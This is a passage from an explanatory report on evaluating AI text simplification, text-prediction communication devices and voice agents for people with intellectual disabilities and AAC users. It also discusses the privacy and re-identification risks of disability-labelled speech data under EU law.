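Real systems make similar mistakes. Satterfield and colleagues built an AI tool that simplifies medical text according to the Minimized Text Complexity guidelines. Their example is a public leaflet warning that untreated sleep apnoea raises the risk of stroke and heart attack. The tool simplified this to "can lead to more problems", which is short and true but gives a reader little reason to act.

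When Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify 12 documents, five practitioners found missing definitions in 11 of the simplified versions, inaccuracies in 5 and lost information in 3. GPT-4o defined none of the 54 technical terms that needed an explanation, even though its instructions included guidelines from disability-led organisations. In one case it replaced the legal definition of second-degree murder with a phrase about "serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

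The older simplifier that Säuberli and colleagues tested often dropped details too. They wrote 36 questions about specific details in 12 texts, and the simplified texts no longer contained the answers to 9 of the questions. They excluded those questions to keep the comparison of comprehension fair. But in a medicine leaflet, a missing answer is itself a failure, so an evaluator should count it.

People who need a text simplified can seldom tell what the simplified version leaves out, because the original is too hard for them to read. Someone who can read the original has to list its facts, conditions and warnings, then check each one against the simplified version.

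### What readers have understood

Studies that test people with intellectual disabilities on chat answers or automatically simplified text are few and small. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a paper on disabled people's use of generative AI, lists neurodivergent, blind and deaf users among the groups that earlier work has studied. Findings from those groups may not apply to people with intellectual disabilities.

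The most careful test is by Säuberli and colleagues, who recruited 18 adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 people without cognitive impairments, mostly students. Each person read 12 German texts on a tablet. Some texts were in their original form, some had been simplified by professionals, and some had been simplified by a language model called mBART. Participants rated how easy each text was, then answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still in view.

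The adults with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the comparison group 92.8%. Each question had four options, so guessing would average 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the first group knew about 30% of the answers.

The professional versions were easiest for both groups, but the differences between versions were smaller for the readers with intellectual disabilities. Automatic simplification helped these readers only modestly, and the comparison group found the automatically simplified text no easier than the original. The researchers expected newer language models to do better than mBART, so the study is more useful as a guide to measurement than as an assessment of today's assistants.

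Reading speed was a misleading measure of how easy readers found the texts. The readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words a minute, faster than the comparison group's 168, because some skimmed or skipped the texts.

Satterfield and colleagues tested their tool with three adults with Down syndrome and two with autism, using each person's own medical report. With the original report, all five were unsure whether they had understood the doctor's instructions, and only one could find their diagnosis unaided. With the simplified version, all five made correct statements about their instructions and medicines, and all preferred it. *MTCAI* (2026), a journal article named after the tool, reports the same five-person trial.

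This is encouraging, but everyone saw the simplified version second, after an interview about the same report, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. The sample is also too small to rule out frequent failures, since a tool that failed 45% of readers would still succeed with all five about 5% of the time.

Much larger studies exist for general readers. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a Google study, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts. Those who read simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly, whether or not they could look back at the text. Looking back might matter more for people with intellectual disabilities. In the Austrian study, they could typically repeat a sequence of four or five digits, compared with seven for the comparison group, so they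 may find it harder to recall an answer that has scrolled off the screen. A test should therefore include questions asked when the text is no longer visible.

### Testing understanding without an automatic yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer yes whatever the question. *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (Sigelman and colleagues, 1981) described it in interviews with people with intellectual disabilities and warned that answers to yes-or-no questions were likely to be invalid. A person may say yes because they didn't understand the question, want to please the interviewer or want the interview to end.

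Users who say they understood when they didn't can greatly inflate the results of a product test. Suppose 60 of 100 users understand an answer and say yes when asked "Did you understand?", but 32 of the other 40 also say yes. The evaluator would record 92% comprehension instead of 60%. A chat assistant that ends its answers with "Does that make sense?" and logs the reply has the same problem.

Evaluators can check for automatic yes answers by asking opposite questions at different points, such as "Do you take the tablet with food?" and "Do you take the tablet when your stomach is empty?" If the person says yes to both, at least one answer is unreliable. Either-or questions avoid this problem, but some people may pick whichever option came last, so evaluators should vary the order.

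Teach-back is a stronger method. The evaluator asks the person to explain the instruction in their own words or show what they would do. For the medicine example, the person could put sweets into a pill box for one day, then choose what to do in situations such as "You have a headache and there is ibuprofen in the cupboard" or "Your poo is black". The evaluator scores each of the seven facts separately, because a total of six out of seven could hide a missed bleeding warning.

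Asking people what they would do in a situation tests understanding better than asking them to repeat the text, since a person can read a sentence aloud without understanding it. People whose speech is hard to follow can answer by pointing or acting out what they would do. Repeating the task the next day, without the text, tests whether they remember it.

Satterfield and colleagues' most convincing results come from similar questions about each person's instructions and medicines. All five participants also said they could read the summary and wouldn't need help. Acquiescence could explain some of that, but probably not all, because the same people had been willing to call the original reports hard and confusing.

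Picture scales can be less informative than questions, though they seem friendlier. Säuberli and colleagues used a five-point scale with words, colours and faces. Among readers with intellectual disabilities, it was the worst of their four measures at telling easy texts from hard ones. People who had stopped reading could still tap a face. Participants may also have interpreted the faces or the steps differently, since the researchers kept the instructions brief to avoid overloading them.

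If an evaluator needs ratings, a scale with two or three points is probably enough, once participants have practiced with one very easy and one very hard text. Showing some items twice also helps, because a person who calls the same text easy and then hard half an hour later may be guessing. Averaging many such answers won't show which text is clearer.

### When support people answer

Parents, carers and support workers often answer on a person's behalf as proxy respondents. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI health tools for older adults with cognitive impairment, 31 of the 45 people took part directly and caregivers represented the other 14. *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026) asked parents about technology to help adults with intellectual disabilities live independently.

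Leaving out proxies would exclude people who can't take part in an interview, often those with the most severe impairments. But proxies can report what a person did more reliably than what the person understood or felt. A mother can report whether her son took his tablets, but she can only guess whether he understood why or found the assistant condescending, and her worries about safety may bias her guess. A guardian can have the authority to sign a consent form without knowing what the person understood.

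Evaluators should label proxy answers (those given on the person's behalf) and report them separately. They should also record any help the person gets during a test. If a support worker reads a question aloud, the test still measures the person's understanding, but if the worker rephrases the question until the person answers correctly, it measures what the two can do together.

Testing users together with the person who usually supports them can also be worthwhile. All five people in the study by Satterfield and colleagues said they turned to their parents for medical information, so testing someone reading alone doesn't show how they normally manage. Having each person do the task once alone and once with their usual support would show how much the assistant helps in each case.

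### Treating the user as a capable adult

A chat assistant should simplify the wording of an answer without limiting what the user can learn from it. If a woman with Down syndrome asks whether she can drink beer with her tablets, a respectful answer gives the risk in simple words and leaves the decision to her. "Ask your carer" is equally easy to read, but it withholds information that another adult would get.

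An evaluator can test whether a chat assistant treats users with intellectual disabilities differently by sending the same question twice, once with a sentence disclosing an intellectual disability and once without. Shorter sentences after the disclosure may be a useful adjustment, but missing facts, fewer choices or a new referral to a carer would be a warning sign. Dash and colleagues used similar paired questions in their AccessEval benchmark and found more bias and misinformation in answers to questions about disability.

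Tone is harder to measure by counting. *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* compared the wording of five easy-read health documents with that of their standard versions, examining how it represented people with intellectual disabilities and what stance the writer took towards the reader. Evaluators could analyse paired chat answers in the same way, but users are the best judges of whether an answer is patronising. In the medicine example, "poo" is clearer than "stools", but some adults may find it childish. The evaluator should offer both words and ask which one the person would want their doctor to use.

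### Simulated users and expert raters

Recruiting people with intellectual disabilities takes time, so a developer may want to simulate users with a language model instead. Simulated users are useful for finding bugs because they can send thousands of misspelt or incomplete messages without tiring participants. They can also show whether the assistant asks a clear question when a message such as "tablet stuck" could mean two things.

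Simulated users are poor evidence of comprehension, because the model playing the user can understand the answer and has to imitate difficulty with it. Its mistakes will reflect what its training data suggests about disability. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models such as ChatGPT reproduced stereotypes about neurodivergent people. A simulated reader might misunderstand every negative sentence, for example, when the real readers in research cited by Säuberli and colleagues mostly understood them.

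A developer who wants to rely on simulation should first check it against real readers, question by question, because a simulated group could match the 47.5% average from Austria while getting different questions wrong. Säuberli and colleagues published anonymised data from most of their participants, which developers could use for a first check.

Expert raters are much better at judging whether a simplification keeps the original's content. They can compare the two texts, which the intended reader often can't, and Kumar and colleagues' practitioners found missing definitions and changed meanings that no readability formula would detect. But a text that an expert finds clear may still be unclear to someone with an intellectual disability. In the Austrian study, the comparison group rated the professional simplifications much easier than the originals, while readers with intellectual disabilities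 rated the two almost the same. *Cripping AI* criticises the common practice of treating non-disabled people's judgments as the correct labels.

It makes sense to use simulation first to find faults, then experts to check facts and warnings, and then people with intellectual disabilities to test whether answers are understandable and respectful. These testers should be paid. Šveřepa and El Amrani write in *We want to understand the world we live in* that easy-to-read formats have already created jobs for people with intellectual disabilities. They also warn that plain-language documents made with AI don't always make sense. Paid testers could catch this problem before an answer reaches other users.

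## Communication devices that predict or write text for the user

A communication device with text prediction writes part of what the user says, and listeners usually can't tell which part. So an evaluator needs to find out both how much faster the device makes the user and whether the words it speaks are the ones the user meant.

### Writing by switch, eye gaze or symbol

People who can't use a keyboard write by selecting items on a screen. With eye gaze, a camera tracks where the user is looking, and the device selects a letter once their gaze has rested on it for a set time, such as one second. With a switch, the user makes a single movement, such as pressing a button, blinking or puffing air, when the device reaches the item they want.

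Nomon is a single-switch system that shows a small rotating clock beside each letter and word. The user activates the switch when the clock beside the item they want reaches noon. If several clocks have similar timing, the user repeats the movement until the software can identify the intended item. People who don't read or spell can select picture symbols or speech sounds instead.

Writing with these devices is slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rates as low as 2 words a minute on some devices with over 150 in speech. At those rates, a 12-word sentence takes six minutes to write and about five seconds to say. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) cites an average of about 5 words a minute for AAC users who can't speak.

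### Predicting letters, words and sentences

A device can reduce the number of selections a user has to make by predicting what comes next. The smallest unit it can predict is a letter. In Dasher, where the user steers a pointer through nested boxes of letters, more likely letters get bigger boxes, which are easier to hit. In Nomon, a good letter prediction can reduce the number of switch movements needed.

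Getting a letter prediction out of a modern language model is awkward, because these models work with tokens, which are word fragments of varying length. Gaines and Vertanen give the example of a user who has typed "yeste" on the way to "yesterday". The software may split those letters into "y" and "este", which the model has rarely seen, because the finished word splits differently. The model then gives "r" a probability of only 0.0047 as the next letter. Their solution has four steps:

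1. Delete the unfinished word and keep the words before it.
2. Have the model write the word again from the start, in any fragments, and keep only the versions that match the letters the user typed.
3. Follow each version until it goes at least one letter further than the user did.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the versions that continue with the same letter, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.

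The probability of "r" rises to 0.9999.

The same models can suggest whole words. Gaines and Vertanen simulated a keyboard with five word suggestions and an imaginary user who made no mistakes and took every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. Their best model saved this user 65.2% of keystrokes, compared with 59.7% for an older statistical model.

Extra training on everyday chat helped on four sets of conversational messages, but not on prepared talks written by a Dasher user with ALS, where savings were 63.1% before the training and 62.7% after. The talks averaged 94 characters per sentence, compared with 31 to 40 in messages that the researchers paid crowd workers to make up. A developer who tested only on the crowd workers' messages would have expected the training to help this user too.

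Sentence prediction saves the user the most typing but also leaves the most room for error. In one version, the user types the first letter of each word and a language model expands the letters into a sentence. Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, show that the letters can be ambiguous. For example, "h w t g o a p" could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception".

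In one simulation, Gemini 3 Pro proposed five full sentences for each abbreviation. When it had information about the scene and the speaker's mood and purpose, at least one of the five had the right meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice the rate without that information. No users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) took part, and a second language model judged whether the meanings matched.

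The 88% is probably higher than a real device would achieve, because a language model wrote the test sentences to fit a given scene, mood and purpose, and the prompt then supplied the same details. A real device would have to work out these details or ask the user to enter them. On opening lines that people wrote about photographs, the figure was 73%.

Products and prototypes already use some of this context. Lingraphica (2026), which makes communication devices, launched a tool in July that transcribes speech and suggests responses to it. Speak Ease, a prototype by Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), combines the user's text and voice with cues about the conversation partner and the emotional tone. When suggestions are based on a transcript, an error in transcribing the other person's question may produce fluent replies that answer a different question.

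### Speed, keystroke savings and correction cost

Words per minute measures how fast a user produces text. Researchers usually count every five characters, including spaces, as one word, so that long and short words are comparable:

Words per minute = (characters ÷ 5) ÷ minutes

Keystroke savings measure how much selecting the user avoids:

Keystroke savings = (keystrokes without prediction − keystrokes with prediction) ÷ keystrokes without prediction

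A fair count includes every action the user takes, such as choosing a suggestion or opening a menu. Correction cost is the number of extra actions or the extra time the user needs to fix wrong predictions.

Suppose a user writes a 60-character sentence, which takes 60 actions without prediction and 13 with good predictions. Suppose also that one time in three, a prediction goes wrong and takes 20 more actions to repair.

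| Case | Actions | Keystrokes saved |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 60 | 0% |
| Every prediction right | 13 | 78% |
| A wrong prediction, repaired | 33 | 45% |
| Average, with one in three needing repair | about 20 | 67% |

A simulation with a perfect user would give a 78% saving in actions. The average saving of 67% does not show that one sentence in three takes two and a half times as many actions as the others, which may matter more to someone who tires quickly.

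Neither figure shows whether prediction makes the user faster, because reading the suggestions also takes time. Suppose it adds one second to each action. Someone who types a 60-letter message on a phone at half a second per letter takes 30 seconds without prediction. With prediction, they take 20 actions of 1.5 seconds each, which is also 30 seconds. Someone who needs 3.5 seconds to select each letter by eye gaze goes from 210 seconds to 90 with prediction.

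Those typing speeds are close to the ones Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) measured for phone typists and a man with ALS in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*. The same keystroke savings can therefore more than double one person's speed and leave another's unchanged, so a test on fast typists is a poor guide to how much slow typists would benefit.

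### When the user accepts a sentence they didn't mean

A user is the author of a message if it says what they wanted to say and they would stand by the wording. Who typed the letters matters much less. AAC users often store phrases before a meeting and play them with one press, and those messages are entirely their own. In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices. Some rehearse their stored phrases and adjust the spelling or add commas until the synthetic voice pronounces and paces them properly.

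Selecting a suggested phrase is weaker evidence of authorship than writing one, because rejecting the suggestion may take too much time or effort. Suppose a man who types by eye gaze wants to say "I would like to stay at home today". He enters the first letter of each word, and the closest suggestion is "I would like to stay at home tonight". To change the last word, he would have to select it, type five letters and confirm, which is about seven actions. At 3.5 to 5 seconds each, that takes about 25 to 35 seconds while somebody waits. He accepts "tonight", and his carer, thinking he is willing to go out that afternoon, gets his coat.

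This would look like a success in the device's log. He used nine actions for a 36-character sentence, a saving of 75%, and made no corrections. If he had fixed the word, he would have used 16 actions for 34 characters, a saving of 53%. Leaving the error in raises his keystroke savings, and the figures may look better the more tired he is.

Authorship is harder to judge when a suggestion adds something the user hadn't planned to say but is happy with. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user. While he was describing a research study, his device offered to finish the sentence with a phrase about analysing themes in the responses. He hadn't intended to say it, but it was accurate and he accepted it. By the definition above, he is the author, because he agreed with the sentence and could easily have kept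 typing. He also noticed that suggestions sometimes pulled conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary, so even suggestions that may be acceptable individually can together change what a person talks about.

Authorship also depends on what listeners believe. One person Beneteau and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would "produce something we would not say" or reinforce the belief that AAC users don't express their own thoughts. After major speeches, people had asked him how the machine knew what to say. A 2023 study by Valencia and colleagues (cited by Weinberg and his co-authors) had already found that AAC users worried about seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated replies.

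### Simulations, stand-in typists and AAC users

Cai and colleagues (2024) tested one system, SpeakFaster, in all three ways and showed how much the results can differ. SpeakFaster expands the first letters of words into sentences and lets the user spell out or replace any words it gets wrong.

| Test | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A program that made no mistakes | 66% of keystrokes saved, against 48% with an ordinary predictive keyboard |
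| Phone typing | 19 people who don't use AAC | 13% faster with set dialogues, 10% slower when making up their own replies |
| Eye gaze in a lab | One man with ALS | 6.5 words a minute against 4.1 with set dialogues, and 6.4 against 4.4 with his own replies |
| Eye gaze in daily surroundings | Another man with ALS | 10.4 words a minute against 8.1 |

The first man with ALS saved 36% of keystrokes on the set dialogues, about half of what the simulation predicted for a perfect user. But he gained much more speed than the stand-in phone typists, because each keystroke took him several seconds.

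The results for the two men are also uncertain. The first man's gain with his own replies could be due to chance. The second man's baseline came from six months of conversations with family and carers, but his SpeakFaster figure came from 27 phrases in test dialogues with a researcher, so the two conditions differed in more than the software.

Some newer studies still test people who aren't the intended users. *Multimodal Appearance-based Gaze-Controlled Virtual Keyboard* (Meena and Salvi, 2025) tested 20 able-bodied people typing with a mouse, an eye tracker and an ordinary webcam. They typed 12.6 letters a minute (about 2.5 words) with the eye tracker and 10.9 (about 2.2 words) with the webcam. This is a reasonable way to compare cameras, but it doesn't show how well they would follow the gaze of someone with involuntary movements or tired eyes.

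Two studies led by Weinberg give a better idea of how AAC users work with AI suggestions. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users about humour, then had five of them try interfaces designed to help them make a joke before the moment passed. In one, the user picked parts of the conversation to joke about, while in another the language model wrote the whole joke.

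The first of these interfaces scored best for balancing expression and timing by a small margin, but some participants preferred the fully automatic one. The researchers concluded that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical. That seems plausible, but the conversations were role-played with a researcher. For one participant, another researcher also had to operate the screen, so the ratings are weak evidence of how quickly she could have used it alone.

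*I, Robot?* is longer and more realistic, but it covers only one person. Weinberg recorded the 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months. After filtering out messages he didn't want to share or have the model imitate, he trained a version of GPT-4.1 mini on the rest and used its suggestions every day for three months.

He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In those messages he averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 without suggestions. Even if the suggestions caused the whole difference, they would raise his average over all messages by only about a quarter of a word a minute. They may not have caused all of it, because he accepted them where they fitted best, such as when explaining his research. In one research meeting he accepted nine suggestions in full, totaling 74 words. During two hours in an airport he rejected all 130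 suggestions.

Weinberg types on an ordinary phone keyboard, about six times as fast as the average that Gaines and Vertanen cite. Someone who types at 5 words a minute might accept far more suggestions and gain far more speed, but would also find it harder to reject bad ones. His results therefore don't establish how prediction affects authorship for the slowest users.

People with cognitive or language impairments are largely missing from these studies. Weinberg's conclusions assume users who can read and have no cognitive impairment, and everyone whom Beneteau and colleagues interviewed could read. Al-Tamimi and colleagues studied an app for people with aphasia, but their study was qualitative and covered acceptability and usability. A person with aphasia may recognise the right sentence among five or choose a fluent one that is close but wrong, and only testing with people who have aphasia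 can show how often each happens.

### Measuring whether the message was right

Frisch and colleagues propose replacing a single speed score with several kinds of evidence. Their paper discusses AI features that they haven't tested with AAC users.

Some researchers recommend having users compose their own messages as well as copy set phrases. Copying makes errors easy to count because the right answer is known, but it leaves out deciding what to say. The system Cai and colleagues tested made phone typists faster on set dialogues but slower when they wrote their own replies, so a copying test alone would have wrongly suggested that it also speeds up writing replies.

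The messages chosen for participants to type in a test can be unrealistically easy to predict. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* reports typing speeds 1.4 to 2.3 times those of three other methods in a test with ten participants, but the messages expressed only four patient needs, such as being hot or wanting to change position. Frisch and colleagues suggest adding phrases with rare words and asking people to write things they expect the device to get wrong. Names and passwords matter because a device that makes them hard to enter limits what the user can say.

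When users compose freely, evaluators have no reference text, so the researchers suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much control they had over it. This would catch the error of the man who said "tonight" when he meant "today", if he remembers what he meant. It might miss messages where the suggestion changed his mind. Weinberg and his co-authors cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants influenced both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. The logs are also private conversations, which some users won't want anyone else to read.

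For a small sample of messages, an evaluator could reduce the memory problem by asking the user to give their intended message in a few keywords, such as "home, today", before any suggestion appears. Randomly switching suggestions off for some messages would show whether people say different things without them. It would also give a fairer speed comparison than Weinberg's, since the user wouldn't choose which messages had help.

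Task success measures whether a message has the effect the user intended. For example, the user might ask someone to fetch a particular jumper, and the evaluator checks whether that person brings the right one. In at least some trials, this person should be a stranger, because a carer who knows the user's habits may bring the right jumper even if the sentence is wrong.

User effort should be measured separately. Frisch and colleagues suggest counting physical actions, such as switch presses, and using questionnaires or eye tracking to estimate mental effort. They also expect tired users to accept longer predictions more often. A higher acceptance rate late in the day could therefore mean that the suggestions are helping or that the user is too tired to correct them. Asking users to rate the accuracy of messages written early and late in the day would help distinguish these explanations.

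A device's voice is also part of the message. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries. Most rated their current voice as good enough for practical purposes, but a majority rated it as hard to personalise. Non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents gave their voices lower ratings for matching their identity. The researchers propose asking users whether their voice feels like an extension of themselves.

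A synthetic voice may no longer deserve a good rating after its model is updated. Weinberg had spent months refining an AI voice with an Argentine accent when ElevenLabs, the company behind it, updated its model. The accent then sometimes shifted mid-sentence. Evaluators of synthetic voices should therefore record the model version and repeat the evaluation after each update.

### Calling a company with a synthetic voice

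AAC users also have to deal with other organisations' voice systems, and the system may repeat its question or end the call while they are still typing. Someone who types a whole reply before playing it is silent first and then speaks fluently, whereas a speaker with aphasia may pause in the middle of a sentence. At 5 words a minute, "remind me to take my tablets at eight" takes about 90 seconds to write and a few seconds to play.

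As well as allowing longer pauses within a turn, the agent needs to wait much longer for a reply to begin, or offer the caller a text channel. Some AAC users play a stored message explaining that they use a device and need time to type. An evaluator could play such a message at the start of a call, wait 90 seconds before each answer, and check whether the agent waits for the reply. The test should use the voices of real communication devices.

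A caller who responds in time may still be cut off because of how they sound. One man whom Beneteau and colleagues interviewed said that bank staff had hung up on him because they thought he was AI. Software that screens calls for synthetic voices could reject every AAC user who calls. If one caller in 1,000 uses a speech device and the software rejects all of them, the overall rate of wrongly rejected calls rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so the bank might never notice. Evaluators should report the rejection rate for AAC callers separately.

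Beneteau and colleagues recommend making the origin of synthetic speech clear, so that listeners can tell an AI agent's words from a person's. Text prediction makes such labels hard to assign. In the 60-character example, the device supplied most of the letters, but the message could still be entirely the user's own. A label based on how much text the software generated would attribute that message to a machine. The slowest typists depend most on prediction, so their messages would be labeled this way most often.

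These failures can be dangerous when the call is urgent. In Stamma's *It became an endless loop. I had to hang up*, a person with a severe stammer, who prefers to communicate by email and written notes, describes living alone and having had three heart attacks. When they pressed their personal alarm, an AI voice answered and asked how it could help. They write that good human responders begin with questions they can answer with "yes". An emergency line should be tested with callers who can manage only one word or a key press, and scored on whether help arrives.

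## What disability-labelled data reveals, and who can consent to it

A bank can report how often its software rejects callers who use speech devices only if it knows which callers use them. Most findings about unequal service need the same kind of information. Moure and colleagues could show that recognisers do far worse for people with cerebral palsy than for people with Parkinson's disease only because SAP records each speaker's diagnosis. Muller and colleagues point out that if SAP had recorded its speakers only as "mixed", 60% of the speakers with dysarthria in their own CANDOR collection would have fallen into a single group that nobody could analyse by condition.

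A disability label is medical information that the person may have shared with very few people. More detailed labels make it easier to see whom the models serve badly, but they also make it easier to identify the people in the data.

### Declared, rated and inferred labels

A declared diagnosis is one that the person or their doctor reported, such as "stroke". A clinician's rating describes how the speech sounds without naming a cause. An inferred diagnosis is a guess that software makes from the recording.

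SAP stores each speaker's declared diagnosis separately from the ratings, which speech-language pathologists have given to only some of the recordings. According to *Time vs. Layer* (2026), a study of how models represent dysarthric speech, each rated recording has scores for up to 12 of 45 possible qualities. None of the rated recordings that Moure and colleagues used came from stroke survivors. Deleting the diagnoses would therefore leave detailed health information about some people and none about others.

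Deleting the ratings as well would still leave the audio. *Time vs. Layer*, *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* and *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026) all use models to estimate clinicians' ratings from SAP audio. These models estimate how impaired the speech is, not which illness caused it, but *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) notes that speech recordings also support automated systems for detecting disorders. Everyone in the SAP collection has one of five conditions, so simply being in it reveals a disability and makes the diagnosis easier to guess.

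Inferred diagnoses can also do harm when they are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people with Parkinson's disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 callers, ten of whom have the disease, it would flag nine people correctly and 99 wrongly. More than nine in ten of the flagged callers would have a false diagnosis in the company's records, and they would probably never find out. The diagnostic categories are also open to dispute. In *Cripping AI*, Tang and colleagues argue that many diagnostic frameworks lack consensus or explanatory validity.

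### A small group and a few harmless details

The hidden test sets for the 2026 SAP challenge include 24 people who have had a stroke. The organisers publish only the number of speakers with each condition. If somebody also listed each speaker's sex, age band (one of five) and region (one of four), there would be 40 possible combinations for 24 people. The table shows how many of them, on average, would be the only person with their combination if every combination were equally likely.

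| Details listed for each speaker | Possible combinations | Speakers with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0 |
| Sex, region and two age bands | 16 | about 5 |
| Sex, region and five age bands | 40 | about 13 |
| The same, plus three levels of severity | 120 | about 20 |

Real speakers would be less evenly spread because strokes mostly affect older people, so the 16-combination row may be more realistic than the 40-combination one. Even so, adding a severity label, which evaluators have good reason to want, would make most of the group unique.

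If a dataset includes only one woman in her fifties from a particular region who has had a stroke, a colleague or relative who knows that she took part could identify her record. They could then look up her severity rating and, with access to the recordings, hear everything she said. A stranger couldn't identify her from those details alone, because many women in their fifties in any large region have had a stroke.

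The problem is worse when a dataset contains only one person, as in much of the research on personalised recognisers and four of the collections in CANDOR. Muller and colleagues explain that an ordinary description of such a dataset gives the country, condition, institution, protocol and date of the agreement, which is enough for anyone with the institution's patient list to identify the person. They therefore published only the language and the broad type of condition. Senette similarly left out how the Alexa user with Down syndrome was recruited. Paulo Condado, by contrast, published the results for his own voice under his own name, which was his choice to make.

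### The voice as an identifier

A voice recording can identify its speaker even with no other details attached. Speaker-matching software compares features such as pitch, vocal tract resonance and speaking style to decide whether two recordings are of the same person. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) tested such software on more than 3,800 people with speech disorders. Muller and colleagues give the software's average equal error rate as 0.89%. This means that when the software is set so that both error rates are equal, it wrongly matches just under 1% of pairs from different speakers and misses just under 1% of pairs from the same speaker.

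People with dysarthria were about as easy to match by voice as healthy speakers, while adults with dysphonia (a disorder of the voice itself, such as hoarseness) were easier. Intelligibility made no difference, so someone whose words no recogniser can transcribe is no harder to identify by voice than anyone else.

Disability labels can make a weak voice match much more certain. If someone has a woman's voicemail message and searches for her voice in a collection of 2,300 speakers that includes her, software with an error rate of 0.89% would match the message to her own recording and to about 20 other people's, so only about 5% of the matches would be right. If the collection marks 24 speakers as stroke survivors, and the searcher knows she has had a stroke, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.2, and a match would be right about five times in six. The searcher would probably do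 worse in practice, because a voicemail and a home recording sound less alike than two recordings from one clinic.

Muller and colleagues tried a published re-identification method on three of their single-person datasets. When they searched among about 2,300 speakers, 1.7% to 14% of the matches were correct for two of the people, and 82% were correct for the third. They could not tell whether the third person's voice or the recording equipment explained the higher rate. When they searched only the person's own dataset, almost every match was correct.

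How easily software can identify a speaker also depends on the type of speech. In experiments that Muller and colleagues cite, repeated sentences produced 0.54 false matches for every true one when the software compared different speaking tasks. The long, held vowels that clinicians use to assess the voice produced 98.5. When the software compared one held vowel with another, the figure fell to 0.39. A recording of a held vowel is therefore fairly safe only as long as nobody else has a similar recording of that person.

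Volunteers want to know how easily someone could identify them from their voice, but researchers can't reliably tell them. Dufour, Magron and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 speakers after software had disguised their voices (*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, 2026). Which speakers were easiest to re-identify depended on the software, the attacker's method and the amount of speech available.

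### Other people in the data

SAP participants record themselves at home on their own devices. This makes the sound more realistic, but the microphone can also pick up a partner, a child or a telephone call. Senette's nine months of Alexa logs revealed even more, including reminders to take medication and go to the bathroom, dated notes on events in the home, and the times of day when the woman used the device most. She and her caregiver gave consent, but a visitor who talks near a listening device may not know about the study.

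A communication device can store everything its user says through it, including a conversation with a doctor or a complaint about a carer, whereas most people leave no record of what they say aloud. If that carer maintains the device, they may be able to read the complaint.

Logs also expose the people the user talks to. A message such as "I'm sorry about your divorce" reveals a friend's divorce, and devices that transcribe the other person to suggest replies may store both sides of the conversation. Tobias Weinberg removed the messages he didn't want to share before training a model on the rest, but a user can't always know what a friend would want removed.

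### Documented and feared harms

Stigma is the best-documented harm, although the evidence is about how people sound rather than leaked data. An interviewer took a woman's stutter as a sign of incompetence, and bank staff hung up on a man because of his synthetic voice. A disability label could produce the same reaction in people who have never heard the person speak.

The harm that speech data could do to someone's job or insurance is mostly feared rather than documented. There is no well-known case of an employer or insurer using research recordings against a contributor, but this is only weak reassurance because people who are turned down seldom learn the real reason. The fear also has some legal basis in the United States, where the Affordable Care Act stops most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of an existing condition, but sellers of life, disability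 and long-term-care insurance can usually take health into account.

Criminals have already used cloned voices to defraud companies and families. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (2026) shows that SAP recordings are enough to attempt a clone. The study used 17 speech-synthesis systems to generate speech for 193 SAP speakers, and the voice-cloning systems needed only one recording of each person. Its purpose was to help give people a voice, and it didn't test whether a clone would fool a relative or a bank. No well-known fraud of this kind began with a research collection. A criminal would probably find it easier to copy a voicemail greeting or an online video than to apply for access to research data.

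### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, along with biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9 forbids processing either kind unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. Declared diagnoses and clinicians' ratings are clearly health data. Inferred diagnoses probably are too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

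Whether a recording counts as biometric data depends on what someone does with it. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy). A voice profile that matching software calculates from a recording would meet that definition, but an ordinary audio file would not. The Act also defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of biometric data, which seems to cover software that sorts callers by probable disability.

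An evaluator who checks whether a product works worse for disabled people processes health data on purpose. The AI Act originally made an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the changes took effect. The new Article 4a sets six conditions:

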